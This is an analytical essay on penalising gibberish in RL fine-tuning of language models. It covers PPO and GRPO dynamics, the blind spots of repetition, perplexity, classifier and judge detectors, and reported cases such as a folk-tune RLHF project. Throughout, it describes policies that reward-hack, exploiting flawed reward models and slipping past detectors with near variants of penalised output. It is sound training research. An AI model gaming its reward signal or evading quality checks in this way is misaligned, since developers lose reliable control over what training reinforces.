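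Equal advantages still don't lead to equal growth. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible token, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that in the simplest case, where a learner chooses from a short list of options, each option's logit changes on average by its advantage multiplied by its current probability. If the four classes were such a list, B's logit would rise 2.2 times as fast as that of sensible text, because the policy produces B 2.2 times as often. The formula raises both by the same factor, so real updates would initially favour B even more than the formula does.

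The same thing happens with individual tokens. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) show in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that a negative reward lowers the logit of the sampled token and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. By their analysis, clipping, KL penalties and the use of advantages don't change this pattern. Suppose a policy has drifted into nonsense and its probabilities for the next word are 60 per cent "love", 30 per cent "lovely", 9 per cent "joy" and 1 per cent "and", which would begin something more sensible. An update that lowers "love" to 50 per cent raises "lovely" to 38 per cent and "joy" to 10 per cent, but raises "and" only to 1.07 per cent.

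Penalising bad outputs can improve a policy without directly rewarding good ones. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only on its wrong answers, lowering their probability. The share of test problems it solved on one attempt rose from 63.2 to 75.7 per cent, close to the 76.6 per cent that PPO achieved by training on both right and wrong answers. The penalty was enough because the model's next most likely choices were often correct. A policy that has learned to write gibberish is less likely to benefit, because its next choices are likely to be gibberish too.

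The effect is different when the penalised output is already rare. Most of the probability goes to whichever output was already the most likely, and less likely outputs may lose probability even though nobody penalised them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this squeezing. If an equally strong update pushed down "and" instead of "love" in the example above, "love" would rise from 60 to 65 per cent, while "lovely" would fall from 30 to 27 and "joy" from 9 to 7.

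*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes a loss of variety in GRPO training to squeezing. In its mathematics runs, the share of competition problems that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts did not keep rising during training. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on wrong answers alone preserved variety. The two findings are compatible if the wrong answers in Zhu and colleagues' training were mostly ones to which the model gave high probability, since lowering the probability of those answers spreads it across others.

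The effect of a gibberish penalty depends a lot on what the policy mostly writes when the penalty starts to apply. If it still writes mostly sensible text, penalising an occasional string of nonsense should shift probability towards the sensible text. If one kind of gibberish already dominates, penalising a rarer kind can make the dominant kind more likely.

### Why near variants come first

Suppose a policy writes 20 words, choosing each independently, with a 95 per cent chance of choosing "love" each time. The developers penalise any output in which more than 80 per cent of the words are the same. An output avoids the penalty if it contains at least four words other than "love", which happens 1.6 per cent of the time, or about 16 times in a batch of 1,024. About 14 of those 16 outputs contain exactly four other words, so they barely avoid the penalty. The chance that any output in the batch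 has 15 or more other words is less than one in a trillion.

The reward model probably scores these 16 outputs about as highly as the rest, because they are still mostly "love". They have large positive advantages and everything else has a slightly negative one, so the next batch contains more outputs like these 16. The policy samples text close to what it already writes, and the update makes the highest-scoring samples more likely, without any search for a loophole.

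However, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that an output the policy never samples can still become less likely, either because other outputs become more likely or because the network generalises from similar outputs that training has made less likely. Such generalisation would make near variants of penalised gibberish rarer too. But once the policy has sampled a variant that the detector misses, the update rewards exactly what distinguishes it from the flagged text, in this case the four extra words.

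Ziegler and colleagues give a real example of training that strengthened an existing habit, although no penalty was involved. Their copying summariser was trained from a model that already copied some of the time. The share of news summaries that began with the first three words of the article rose from 10.4 per cent before training to 77.6 per cent afterwards. For Reddit posts, it rose from 1.3 to 28.3 per cent.

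PPO's clipping only slows the policy's changes, so it doesn't prevent this. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* describes a small test with GPT-2 in which any text containing "Nietzsche" received a reward of 1.0, while other text could receive at most about 0.5, for positive sentiment. Every output continued the prompt "Of the existential philosophers,", which the name follows fairly naturally. The name appeared in 85 per cent of outputs after ordinary training, and in 26 per cent after training with a modified algorithm that discouraged tokens with unusually high advantages. Since the reward had only one deliberate flaw, the test couldn't show whether the policy would have moved on to another.

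### Penalties that are too small, or that hit everything

A small penalty may leave the penalised nonsense more common than sensible text. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, two outputs are equally likely at the optimum when the difference in their rewards equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. In the example with three kinds of nonsense, A and sensible text become equally likely at a penalty of 1.55. With a penalty of 1, A still makes up 47 per cent of the output, B 34 per cent and sensible text 16 per cent, so the developers would have the old problem and the new one at the same time.

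PPO can need a larger penalty than this to discourage A at the start of training. At that point the policy writes mostly sensible text, so the value function predicts a reward of about 1, and the KL term is still close to zero. With a penalty of 2, an A output gets a reward of 4, which is 3 more than predicted, so the update still makes A more likely, though more slowly than it would without the penalty. Only a penalty above 5 gives A a negative advantage at this stage.

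With GRPO the threshold is sharper, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has eight outputs, seven of them A and one sensible, and ignore the KL penalty. If the gibberish penalty is 4, A gets a reward of 2 and the sensible output gets 1. The sensible output's advantage is then −2.65, so training makes it less likely. If the gibberish penalty is 6, A's reward falls to 0 and the sensible output's advantage is +2.65, the same as it would be with a penalty of 20. At exactly 5, all eight rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the policy.

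The group also has no effect if all eight outputs are A, however large the penalty. Every reward and the average fall by the same amount, so every advantage is zero. The formula gives the same answer, since subtracting λ from every reward multiplies every weight and Z by exp(−λ/β), which cancels. PPO takes a little longer to reach this point because its value function must first adjust to the penalty. Until it does, every output's reward is lower than predicted, and the updates make all of them less likely without any information about what would be better. Many implementations avoid this by shifting the rewards in each batch so that they average zero.

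Developers could face this problem if they add a penalty after one kind of gibberish has taken over completely, or if their detector flags nearly everything. If they have kept the KL penalty, it still varies between outputs and may slowly pull the policy back. Otherwise, the gibberish penalty has no useful effect until the policy writes something unflagged. According to the calculation with "love", the first such output is far more likely to be a near variant than a sensible sentence. In a GRPO group with seven flagged outputs, a lone B output would get the full advantage of +2.65.

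### Where training departs from the formula

Ziegler and colleagues measured how far PPO falls short of the optimum, using a small model with their positivity classifier as the reward. They estimated the optimal policy by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After their usual 2 million training outputs, PPO's reward was still well below the estimated optimum for the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could make the comparison only for policies fairly close to the reference model, because the optimum at larger KL divergences consists of text that the reference model almost never produces. Most gibberish would be text of that kind, so the exact percentages in the example are not predictions about a real run.

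The formula is probably least realistic about very rare nonsense. In 2 million outputs at the reference model's rates, A would appear about 2,000 times, B 200 times and C 20 times. A class with a probability of 10⁻⁸ would have about a 2 per cent chance of appearing even once. Yet if its reward were 11 and the developers had penalised all the other nonsense, the formula would give it 83 per cent of the best policy's output. PPO would most likely never sample it. A penalty can therefore work in practice even when the formula predicts replacement, because training ends before the replacement appears. This is less likely with near variants, which earlier training may have made much more common than they were in the reference model.

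Some of the penalised gibberish may also remain. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to avoid swear words after the prompt "This man is a", limiting outputs to two tokens so that they could calculate the total probability of a bad output exactly. PPO reduced that probability quickly at first, then made little further progress because the model had almost stopped producing the bad outputs it needed to learn from. In the three-class example, progress towards the optimum after the first penalty would also be slow, because A's probability there is only 0.03 per cent, or about one output in every three batches of 1,024.

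Sensible text can be slow to come back for a similar reason. Hennes and colleagues had a learner play a coin-matching game against an opponent who showed heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner updated its logits by policy gradient, the family of methods to which PPO belongs. It learned to choose heads, then was slow to switch because the update to tails was scaled by the probability of choosing tails, which had become small. When the game included a third option that always lost, the learner's shortfall grew in proportion to the length of the game. Hedge, a method that multiplies each option's weight by an exponential of its reward much as the formula does, adapted quickly. Adding a gibberish penalty halfway through training changes the rewards just as abruptly. If sensible text has become rare by then, policy gradient can raise the probability of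 a more common kind of nonsense faster.

Real training may also end with less of a mixture than the formula predicts. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that under simple gradient ascent without a KL penalty, the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours keeps growing relative to the other, whereas the formula keeps their ratio fixed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that when β is small, a network that can't represent the ideal distribution exactly tends to concentrate on a few high-reward outputs. In the example, penalising A might therefore lead to almost nothing but B, rather than a mixture of B, C and sensible text.

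Barzdukas and colleagues also tested how far training selects among behaviours that a model already has. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two styles, each about half the time. One style gave correct answers to questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised the first style's share of responses to nearly 100 per cent. Accuracy on the B questions, which were identical apart from the label, fell from 40 per cent to zero. The researchers had built in the two styles, so this is a best case for treating a policy as a mixture of fixed classes. Gibberish has less definite boundaries, and training can create new forms of it.

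The timing of a penalty matters because PPO starts each update from the current policy. A penalty present from the beginning can stop A before its near variants become common, while a late one acts on a policy that already produces them. The formula doesn't account for this, since the optimum depends only on the final rewards and is the same whether the developers penalise A on the first day or after it dominates the outputs.

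## How gibberish is detected and what each detector misses

A penalty lowers the reward only of outputs that its detector flags. Most detectors measure one easily computed property of some gibberish, such as repetition or improbable words, so they miss gibberish without that property.

### Blacklists, repetition counts and compression

The simplest detector is a blacklist, which flags any output containing a string from a list. It takes almost no computing time, and developers can see which string caused a flag. But the list contains only nonsense that someone has already noticed. One of Ziegler and colleagues' positivity runs ended in a string that included "These These These". Banning that phrase would miss "These, These, These" and the "Love this ride instantly" that the same classifier rewarded in another run.

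Repetition counts don't need a list. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, studied models that listen and speak at the same time. They took each model's words 32 at a time and calculated

repetition = 1 − (number of different four-word sequences) / (number of four-word sequences)

A passage of 32 words contains 29 four-word sequences. If 9 of them repeat earlier ones, the score is 9/29, or 0.31, just over the 0.30 at which the researchers called a passage repetitive. They chose 0.30 because, in their examples, a phrase occurred at most twice in passages below that score and three times in passages at it. The word "love" written 32 times scores 0.97.

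The formula counts only exact repeats, so a text scores zero if every fourth word is new, because every four-word sequence then includes a new word. "Love this ride Monday love this ride banana love this ride seven" is three quarters the same phrase, yet no four-word sequence occurs twice. Counting three-word sequences would catch it, but those also recur more often in ordinary writing. *Nougat* (2023), a paper on a model that transcribes scientific documents, describes similar loops in which the model alternates between two sentences and sometimes changes a few words, which a strict repetition check would miss.

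Some detectors check only part of the output for loops. The one in *ShortOPD* (2026) compares each of the last 512 tokens with the tokens one to ten places earlier, so it misses a loop that repeats every 11 tokens. It also ignores repetition followed by a clean ending, because it is meant to find outputs that got stuck. If a penalty were based on this detector, a policy could keep the loop and escape the penalty by adding a closing sentence.

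*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) found a related gap in DRY, a popular rule that discourages a model from continuing a repeated passage. DRY acts during generation and doesn't affect training rewards, but it has to recognise repetition much as a training penalty does. To protect legitimate formatting, it stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. All 199 loops that survived it had at most seven tokens between such marks.

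Compression also measures repetition, because programs such as zlib shorten a text by replacing repeated material with references to its earlier occurrence. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, flagged a response if zlib compressed its last 10,000 characters by more than a factor of ten. This check also takes very little compute, and a long exact loop easily exceeds the limit. The loop with "Monday", "banana" and "seven" would shrink considerably but probably not tenfold, since zlib has to store each new word.

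Random letters pass this test because they hardly compress. A letter drawn at random from 26 carries log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits of information, and a plain text file usually uses 8 bits to store it, so compression can shrink random letters by a factor of at most about 1.7. English prose typically shrinks by a factor of two or more. A lower limit on compression could catch random letters in a long response, but a short one gives the program too little earlier text to refer to. The limit would also miss grammatical word salad, which compresses about as well as prose.

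### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the n tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Suppose a four-token sentence has probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Their natural logarithms add up to −6.91, so the average is −1.73 and the perplexity is exp(1.73), or 5.6. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.6 equally likely tokens at each step. For random letters, the probabilities might all be around 1 in 10,000, which gives a perplexity of about 10,000.

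*Are These Even Words?* (2025), which applies perplexity to generated speech, explains that a well-trained model gives natural sequences a higher probability than unnatural ones. A developer can therefore use the reference model to flag any output with a perplexity above, say, 200. PPO with a KL penalty already computes the reference model's log-probabilities, so the detector needs almost no extra computation.

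After a few repetitions in a loop, a language model gives the next one a high probability. Suppose a policy writes "love" 20 times. The reference model might give the first a probability of 0.001, the second 0.05, the third 0.5 and the other 17 a probability of 0.95 each. The perplexity is then 1.8, well below that of the sensible sentence. If the policy continues to 100 repetitions, the perplexity falls to 1.2. A detector that flags only high perplexity therefore misses the loop, and a longer loop falls even further below its threshold.

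Experiments confirm that degenerate text can have low perplexity. According to Chen and Wang, *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that models gave a sentence higher probability the more times it was repeated. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) reports that perplexity fell as the researchers inserted more repeated words into good sentences. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) and *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) both describe degenerate text with low perplexity, and the second sets aside its own perplexity results for that reason.

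Flagging very low perplexity as well can catch some gibberish, but it does not reliably separate gibberish from readable text. In eight examples that Kim and colleagues published, four pieces of gibberish, such as "then a a a a a then a a a", had GPT-2 perplexities of 3.5 to 5.2, while four readable passages had perplexities of 36.8 to 86.0. But across 2,750 one-minute segments of speech, the ranges for gibberish and readable text overlapped, so no single limit could separate them. The result was similar with two newer language models.

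Luo and colleagues' work shows that rewarding predictability in training can produce repetitive text. They trained a "student" model on its own answers to mathematics problems, rewarding each token according to how much more probability a stronger "teacher" model assigned it than the student did. Tokens in repetitive passages had larger advantages than other tokens from the start, but they were too rare to matter much. Then, within about 30 training steps, nearly all answers began running to the length limit, and the share with highly compressible endings rose from almost nothing to between 30 and 60 per cent, although the teacher hadn't changed. A perplexity penalty that increased smoothly with perplexity would also favour loops over sensible text, though its details would differ.

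Averaging also hides brief nonsense. If one token in a 1,000-token answer is random and has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity only from about 5.6 to 5.7. For this reason the developers of a coding model, described in *CWM* (2025), examined single tokens. Some outputs containing gibberish had solved their tasks, so training had reinforced the gibberish along with the solution. The developers began rejecting any output with a token that met both of these conditions:

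- its number in the 128,256-token vocabulary was above 100,000, where the rare tokens are;
- the policy had given it a probability below about 1 in 950,000.

A rare token may be exactly right in its context, but then the policy usually gives it a reasonable probability. The rule stopped the growth of gibberish and did better than detectors that used only probability and position. However, the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes another reasoning model, found the same kind of rule useful for monitoring but neither precise nor sensitive enough for withholding rewards. In its examples, a stray token, in one case Tibetan, interrupts reasoning that then continues mostly as if the token weren't there. *CWM* tuned its limits to avoid false alarms, and limits that suit one model and vocabulary may not suit another.

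This rule works only if the policy assigns low probability to its own gibberish. It does when the gibberish is an accident of sampling, but reinforcement raises the probability of rewarded gibberish, and the rule misses it once that probability is above the limit. The same concern applies to entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. It worked well for Kim and colleagues, with values near zero for readable speech and much higher for most gibberish. But their models produced gibberish because they had broken down in long conversations. A policy that has learned to write "love love love" for a reward probably assigns high probability to the next "love", so its entropy would be low.

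### Language identification, classifiers and judges

A language identifier estimates the probability that a text is in each language it covers, often from the frequencies of short letter sequences. Developers who want English can flag any output whose probability of being English is below some limit. The check is fast and catches drift into another language, along with most random letters. It misses nonsense made of English words, and it can miss a single Tibetan character in a long English answer because one character barely affects the frequencies.

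Letter statistics can also target gibberish directly. Appen's *Text Utterance Collection Smart Validators* describes a detector that learns from English text how often each character follows another, then checks whether a new text is in the normal range. Random typing produces unusual pairs such as "qx", but the detector misses word salad because the words are spelled normally.

A trained classifier can learn less obvious features from labelled examples. The developer madhurjindal, in *autonlp Gibberish Detector 492513457*, reports 97.36 per cent accuracy for a free classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model. It divides text into noise, word salad, mild gibberish and clean text, and needs one pass through a small network for each output. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, turned its output into a penalty by adding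 this term to the reward:

G(x) = −P(x is gibberish)

An output that the classifier rates as 90 per cent likely to be gibberish loses 0.9. Unlike a yes-or-no rule, G(x) gives partial credit. An output rated at 50 per cent loses only 0.5, so training favours it over the first, even if a reader would find both meaningless. The penalty can never exceed 1, so in the earlier example, where nonsense earned 5 more than sensible text, developers would have to multiply the penalty by 5 to cancel that difference.

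The classifier's accuracy applies to text like its own examples, and reinforcement learning can move the policy's output away from such text, as it does from the text a reward model was trained on. In *GenBreak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier, found that it missed nonsense made of punctuation, and added hand-written rules about symbols.

The most flexible detector is a large language model with written instructions. Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash transcripts of one-minute segments and asked whether each was largely uninterpretable as English. To check its answers, they had eight people listen to 40 of the segments without seeing the transcripts, and took the majority verdict. The listeners identified 24 segments as gibberish, including all 20 that Gemini had flagged, so Gemini missed 4. The two agreed on 90 per cent of the sample, but half of the sample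 consisted of flagged segments, so that figure may not hold where gibberish is rarer.

The researchers instructed the judge not to count understandable repetition or irrelevance, because they measured those separately. A penalty based on this judge alone would therefore miss both. The judge also received at most 1,500 characters of each transcript, which is enough for a minute of most speech, but a long written answer could become gibberish after that point. Judging every output would also be expensive, since Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks used 2 million outputs per run and each would need a call to a large model. Like any other learned score, a judge also has errors that training can exploit.

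### Four outputs compared

Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a news report about a flood, and four policies each write a couple of thousand words in the manner of these samples:

- Random letters: "xq vbn trkl pwzz ojf"
- A repeated phrase: "love this ride love this ride love this ride"
- Grammatical word salad: "The quiet invoice swims beneath a loyal Tuesday."
- Fluent text that ignores the prompt: "Bake the loaf for forty minutes and let it cool."

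The results below follow from how the detectors work, and for the classifier and the judges they are expectations rather than measurements.

| Detector | Random letters | Repeated phrase | Word salad | Ignores the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklist of past nonsense | Missed | Missed unless listed | Missed | Missed |
| Repetition score of 0.30 or more | Missed | Flagged | Missed | Missed |
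| Compression by a factor above 10 | Missed | Flagged | Missed | Missed |
| Perplexity above a limit | Flagged | Missed | Depends on the limit | Missed |
| Language identification | Usually flagged | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Gibberish classifier | Flagged | Probably missed | Uncertain | Missed |
| Judge asked only whether the text is understandable | Flagged | Missed | Probably flagged | Missed |
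| Judge shown the prompt and asked about repetition and relevance too | Flagged | Flagged | Probably flagged | Flagged |

The baking instructions are good English, so no detector can flag them without the prompt. Perplexity could be calculated with the prompt included, and the reference model would then assign a low probability to the first words as the start of a summary of a flood. But "forty minutes" is a likely continuation of "Bake the loaf for", so the average over a long answer would hardly change. Most of these detectors would also pass an empty output, because it contains nothing to flag. Kim and colleagues counted silence as a separate failure and sent the judge only segments with at least three words.

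### False alarms

Developers can cover more of the table by running several detectors together, but the false alarms accumulate. If seven detectors each flag 1 per cent of good outputs, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they flag 6.8 per cent. Early in training, when gibberish is rare, most flags may be mistakes. If one output in 1,000 is gibberish, and a detector catches 90 per cent of it but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else, only about 8 per cent of the flagged outputs are gibberish. The penalty then mostly discourages whatever the wrongly flagged outputs have in common.

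Detectors can also flag legitimate text, often because of its form. A song with three four-line verses and a four-line chorus that comes three times, with eight words to a line, scores 0.31 on Kim and colleagues' formula even if nothing else repeats, which is enough to count as repetitive. Computer code reuses lines and variable names, and a rule against runs of punctuation would flag the brackets and semicolons that end many blocks. A poem with surprising word choices can have high perplexity for the same reason that word salad does. An English-only language check penalises a correct translation into Welsh or a bilingual conversation.

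Solutions to mathematics problems also need repetition, since they often restate the same expression several times. Chen and Wang found that the part of DRY that penalises long repeated passages lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. They replaced it with a penalty based on how many times a continuation has already occurred, which stays low for the first few repeats and then rises steeply. This kept accuracy at the level of ordinary sampling, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs, such as lists and records, ran to the length limit.

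A false alarm can also stop training altogether. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes a project that reused Ziegler and colleagues' code to write tunes in ABC, a text notation for music. The code still contained their rule that gave a fixed reward of −1 to any output without a full stop in the right place. ABC doesn't need full stops, and most tunes have none, so every sample received −1 and no tune had an advantage over any other. The project's author hadn't noticed the rule while training on poetry, and had to remove it before training on music could work.

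## Reported cases: what happened when nonsense was penalised

The music project that inherited the full-stop rule also provides the fullest first-hand account of repeatedly penalising nonsense. Most other accounts are a few sentences in an appendix or a training log. Clear reports of one kind of gibberish replacing another within a single run are hard to find. In one account, new nonsense appeared in a later training run, after the developer had changed something. In another, the developers mention two kinds of nonsense without saying which came first, so we can only infer that one replaced the other.

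### Folk tunes in ABC notation

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, ran the project between November 2019 and January 2020 and describes it in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. The policy was a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 that could already write folk tunes in ABC notation. Such models tend to get stuck in repetition. Branwen expected a reward model to fix that, since a token that occurs 20 times in a row should be easy to detect.

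In each round, PPO trained a policy against the current reward model. Branwen collected tunes that the policy had written along the way, listened to them in pairs for about ten seconds each, and chose the better one. The new comparisons went into the dataset, Branwen retrained the reward model, and another PPO run began. There were about 23 rounds, which took more than 40 hours of listening and produced 7,429 hand-rated pairs. (The count is somewhat too high, because each tie went in as two pairs with opposite winners.)

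Some runs crashed, and Branwen stopped others that looked unhealthy. The rest diverged, with the policy settling on one kind of tune that the reward model overrated. A typical example, titled "Jenny", consists almost entirely of the fragment "c/2" repeated.

To avoid rating hundreds of such tunes by hand, Branwen wrote a script that checked each tune before playing it. A tune automatically lost its comparison if it didn't convert into an audio file of reasonable size, or if it contained any blacklisted string from earlier collapses, such as "a a a a" or "222222222". The published blacklist has well over a hundred entries. The script's labels brought the dataset to 25,508 pairs and made up about 71 per cent of it.

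Branwen's script used the blacklist to add training examples in which tunes with blacklisted fragments lost, so the list affected the PPO reward only through the reward model. This could work better than a direct penalty if the reward model generalised from a hundred particular loops to loops in general, but it could also work worse, because even a fragment on the list might not get a low score. Branwen commented in the script that the small reward model seemed unable to learn that exact repetition is bad in general.

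The blacklist did not stop the divergence. Branwen could fix one exploit by rating down all its variants, but a day or two later the next run would collapse into a new one. Branwen also let some policies drift further from the original model on purpose, hoping that labelling whatever they found would improve the reward model. The new exploits were only slightly different from the old ones.

Here one exploit replaced another across successive runs, which differs from the drift towards near variants that can happen within a run. According to the published settings, each PPO run started from the music model, not from the previous round's collapsed policy. The new policy had not learned the old exploit, so it didn't reach a similar one by small steps from it. More likely, the reward model still overrated most kinds of repetition, and the music model was already prone to loops.

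Nearly all the examples of divergence that Branwen published repeat a note, a phrase or a bar, so one kind of loop replaced another. A general repetition detector would probably have caught most of them. Branwen had noticed the pattern and considered failing any tune that compressed too well, but never got around to it.

Early runs diverged within about 3,000 PPO iterations, but some later ones lasted as long as 9,000. Branwen thought the reward model was gradually improving and the exploits were becoming more complex. If so, the labels were working, but far too slowly for one person who could manage about 200 ratings a session.

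#### Changing the KL penalty

Branwen had loosened the KL penalty for music because the original setting seemed to penalise departures from the music model too harshly for the policy to explore. Branwen lowered the starting coefficient from 0.15 to 0.02 and raised the target divergence from 6 nats to 25. Making a tune a thousand times more probable than it was under the music model lowers the reward by 1.04 with a coefficient of 0.15, but by only 0.14 with 0.02.

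The original setting was probably harsh because tunes are long. Ziegler and colleagues chose their target of 6 nats for 24-token continuations, which allows 0.25 nats per token. Branwen's tunes ran to 256 tokens, so the same target would allow only 0.02 nats per token, and the looser target of 25 nats only 0.10.

Branwen later went back to a stronger KL penalty because Ziegler and colleagues hadn't reported any divergence. With the loose penalty, the training curves had bounced twice on the way to a gradual collapse. The stronger penalty kept them steady for a long time, but they then collapsed abruptly, so a steady curve didn't mean the problem had gone.

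#### The final model and its labels

After three months Branwen gave up on fixing the divergence and stopped one last run at about 7,000 iterations, shortly before it would probably have collapsed. Branwen compared tunes from the resulting model and the music model before reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which, and preferred the new model's tune in 93 of 210 pairs, or 44 per cent. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Training brought no visible improvement and may have done slight harm.

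Branwen suspected there were too few ratings, since some of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks had needed up to 60,000. The pairs were also hard to learn from, because two unrelated tunes differ in so many ways that a single verdict carries little information. Ziegler and colleagues had instead compared continuations of the same passage.

Branwen also worried about the automatic labels. By the end, broken tunes made up the overwhelming majority of the dataset, so the reward model may have concentrated on faulty notation and learned little about music. A bug in the published script may have made this worse. Branwen meant to record a tie when both tunes in a pair failed the checks. But the script checks whether the first tune failed before it checks whether both did, so it records a win for the second tune. Because so many tunes were broken, many labels may have ranked one broken tune above another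 at random.

A larger reward model would probably have learned more from the same labels, but larger models can still overrate nonsense. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* trained an attacking model to find nonsense that a leading reward model with 8 billion parameters would overrate. That nonsense scored 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers.

### Gibberish after a measure against repetition

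*Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* (2025), a developer's training log, describes what looks like a change from one kind of nonsense to another. The developer was using GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs that solve visual puzzles. After about 5,000 steps, the outputs grew to the 1,024-token limit and repeated the same text. The developer turned on a repetition penalty and then also saw gibberish. Later, the outputs that reached the limit contained no repeated sequences. The model seemed to go wrong at one token and never recover.

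This is a change across runs, but the repetition penalty was a sampling setting, not part of the reward. Such a setting typically divides the logit of any token that has already occurred by a fixed number if the logit is positive. The developer used 1.05 and later 1.02. With 1.05, a logit of 20 falls to 19.05, which cuts that token's odds against an unused one by a factor of about 2.6. A program has to reuse its variable names, so the setting makes correct tokens less likely as well as repetitive loops.

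The gibberish may therefore have come directly from the altered sampling. A reward penalty can cause a different kind of replacement, in which the policy learns new nonsense because it receives a higher reward than the old. There is no evidence in the log that the gibberish received any reward. The developer listed a reward penalty on repeated sequences as a next step. Raising the KL penalty delayed the overlong outputs but did not prevent them.

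Hong and colleagues trained a language model to write natural-looking instructions for testing another model, and added an explicit gibberish penalty, based on a free classifier, to the reward. They found the penalty easy to satisfy. All their training methods brought it to about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they took to mean that most of the text wasn't gibberish. But they measured this with the same classifier that set the penalty, so any nonsense it failed to detect would have counted as a success.

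RLNVR reports that the model went from copying the prompt to copying the system prompt and other familiar text. This comes closer to one failure replacing another during training, but copied text isn't gibberish, and several penalties were acting at once.

### When every output earns the same reward

A penalty can also go wrong by applying to every sample, as the full-stop rule did in Branwen's music training. Every tune scored −1, so only the KL penalty could still move the policy. Branwen discovered the cause only after rereading Ziegler and colleagues' paper to find out why the training was going so badly.

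The rule could also have done harm. The original model's outputs averaged 0 on the normalised scale, so a tune with a full stop in the right place would typically have earned about 1 more than the rest. PPO would then have favoured full stops, which have nothing to do with the music.

*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a developer's blog post, describes a run that reached identical rewards without any gibberish penalty. The developer wanted a model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward depended only on length:

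reward = −|20 − number of characters|

The policy wrote eight summaries for each post. A 20-character summary earned a reward of 0, and a 30-character one earned −10. Before training had covered 1 per cent of the posts, the policy was answering every prompt with random numbers up to the 256-token limit.

Each of these outputs was about 256 characters long and so earned about −236. Despite the post's title, this isn't reward hacking in the usual sense of exploiting an error in the reward, because the nonsense scored far worse than an ordinary short summary. Training went wrong in some other way, which the post doesn't fully explain, and couldn't recover.

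It couldn't recover because all eight outputs in a group had the same length, which made every advantage zero. The objective then reduced to

−β × KL divergence

with β set to 0.001. The optimiser could improve this only by moving the policy back towards the reference model. It did so quickly, and the reported divergence settled at around 0.05, but the reward stayed flat.

The policy kept writing numbers even though its divergence from the reference model was only 0.05. Training software commonly reports this divergence as an average per token. If it did so here, the total for a 256-token output was almost 13 nats, which is more than either target that Ziegler and colleagues used in their style tasks. Most of the tokens in a long string of digits add little to the total, because the reference model also assigns high probability to more digits once the string has begun.

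The post suggests several remedies, including a larger model, a lower token limit, a stronger KL penalty and a language model that penalises incoherent output, but it doesn't report testing any of them. Penalising incoherence from the start might have helped, while some of the eight summaries were still coherent. After the collapse, the penalty would have lowered all eight rewards equally and had no effect.

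### Penalties that held

The best-documented success is a fixed penalty in mathematics training. Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *T1*, trained a family of reasoning models and gave a reward of −1 to any response with one of these faults:

- repeated word sequences;
- a length above the maximum;
- mixed languages or garbled characters.

The −1 replaced the usual reward, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer containing garbled text therefore also received −1, so training couldn't reinforce gibberish in correct answers, as had happened with the coding model described in *CWM*. For each problem, the developers sampled 64 responses and compared each one with the average of the others. If that average was 0.5, a wrong answer scored 0.5 below it and a flagged response 1.5 below, so the update pushed against gibberish three times as hard as against an ordinary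 mistake.

They tested the penalty on a model with 14 billion parameters by training with and without it:

| Training step | Overlong responses, with penalty | Overlong responses, without | Accuracy, with penalty | Accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| 80 | 2.6% | 4.1% | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| 120 | 1.6% | 16.3% | 81.2% | 76.4% |
| 160 | 0.7% | not given | 81.2% | not given |

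Without the penalty, response length grew explosively after about 100 steps. The penalty applied directly to overlong responses, so the difference in those is expected. The accuracy figures are better evidence that no equally bad failure replaced them. Accuracy was measured on 500 problems, so the gap at step 120 amounts to 24 problems.

Hou and colleagues may have seen one failure replace another. During training, the policy sometimes produced fluent text that made little sense, and the entropy of its responses rose considerably. Checks for repetition, foreign words and garbled characters would miss most such text, so a policy penalised for those cruder kinds of gibberish could plausibly produce it instead. The paper doesn't give the order of events, though, so this text may have appeared before any penalty was in place.

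The developers responded with rules for low-quality text and a perplexity filter. They report that the penalties together prevented collapse. So if one failure did replace another, a second set of detectors was enough to deal with it, whereas Branwen was still adding to the blacklist after 23 rounds.

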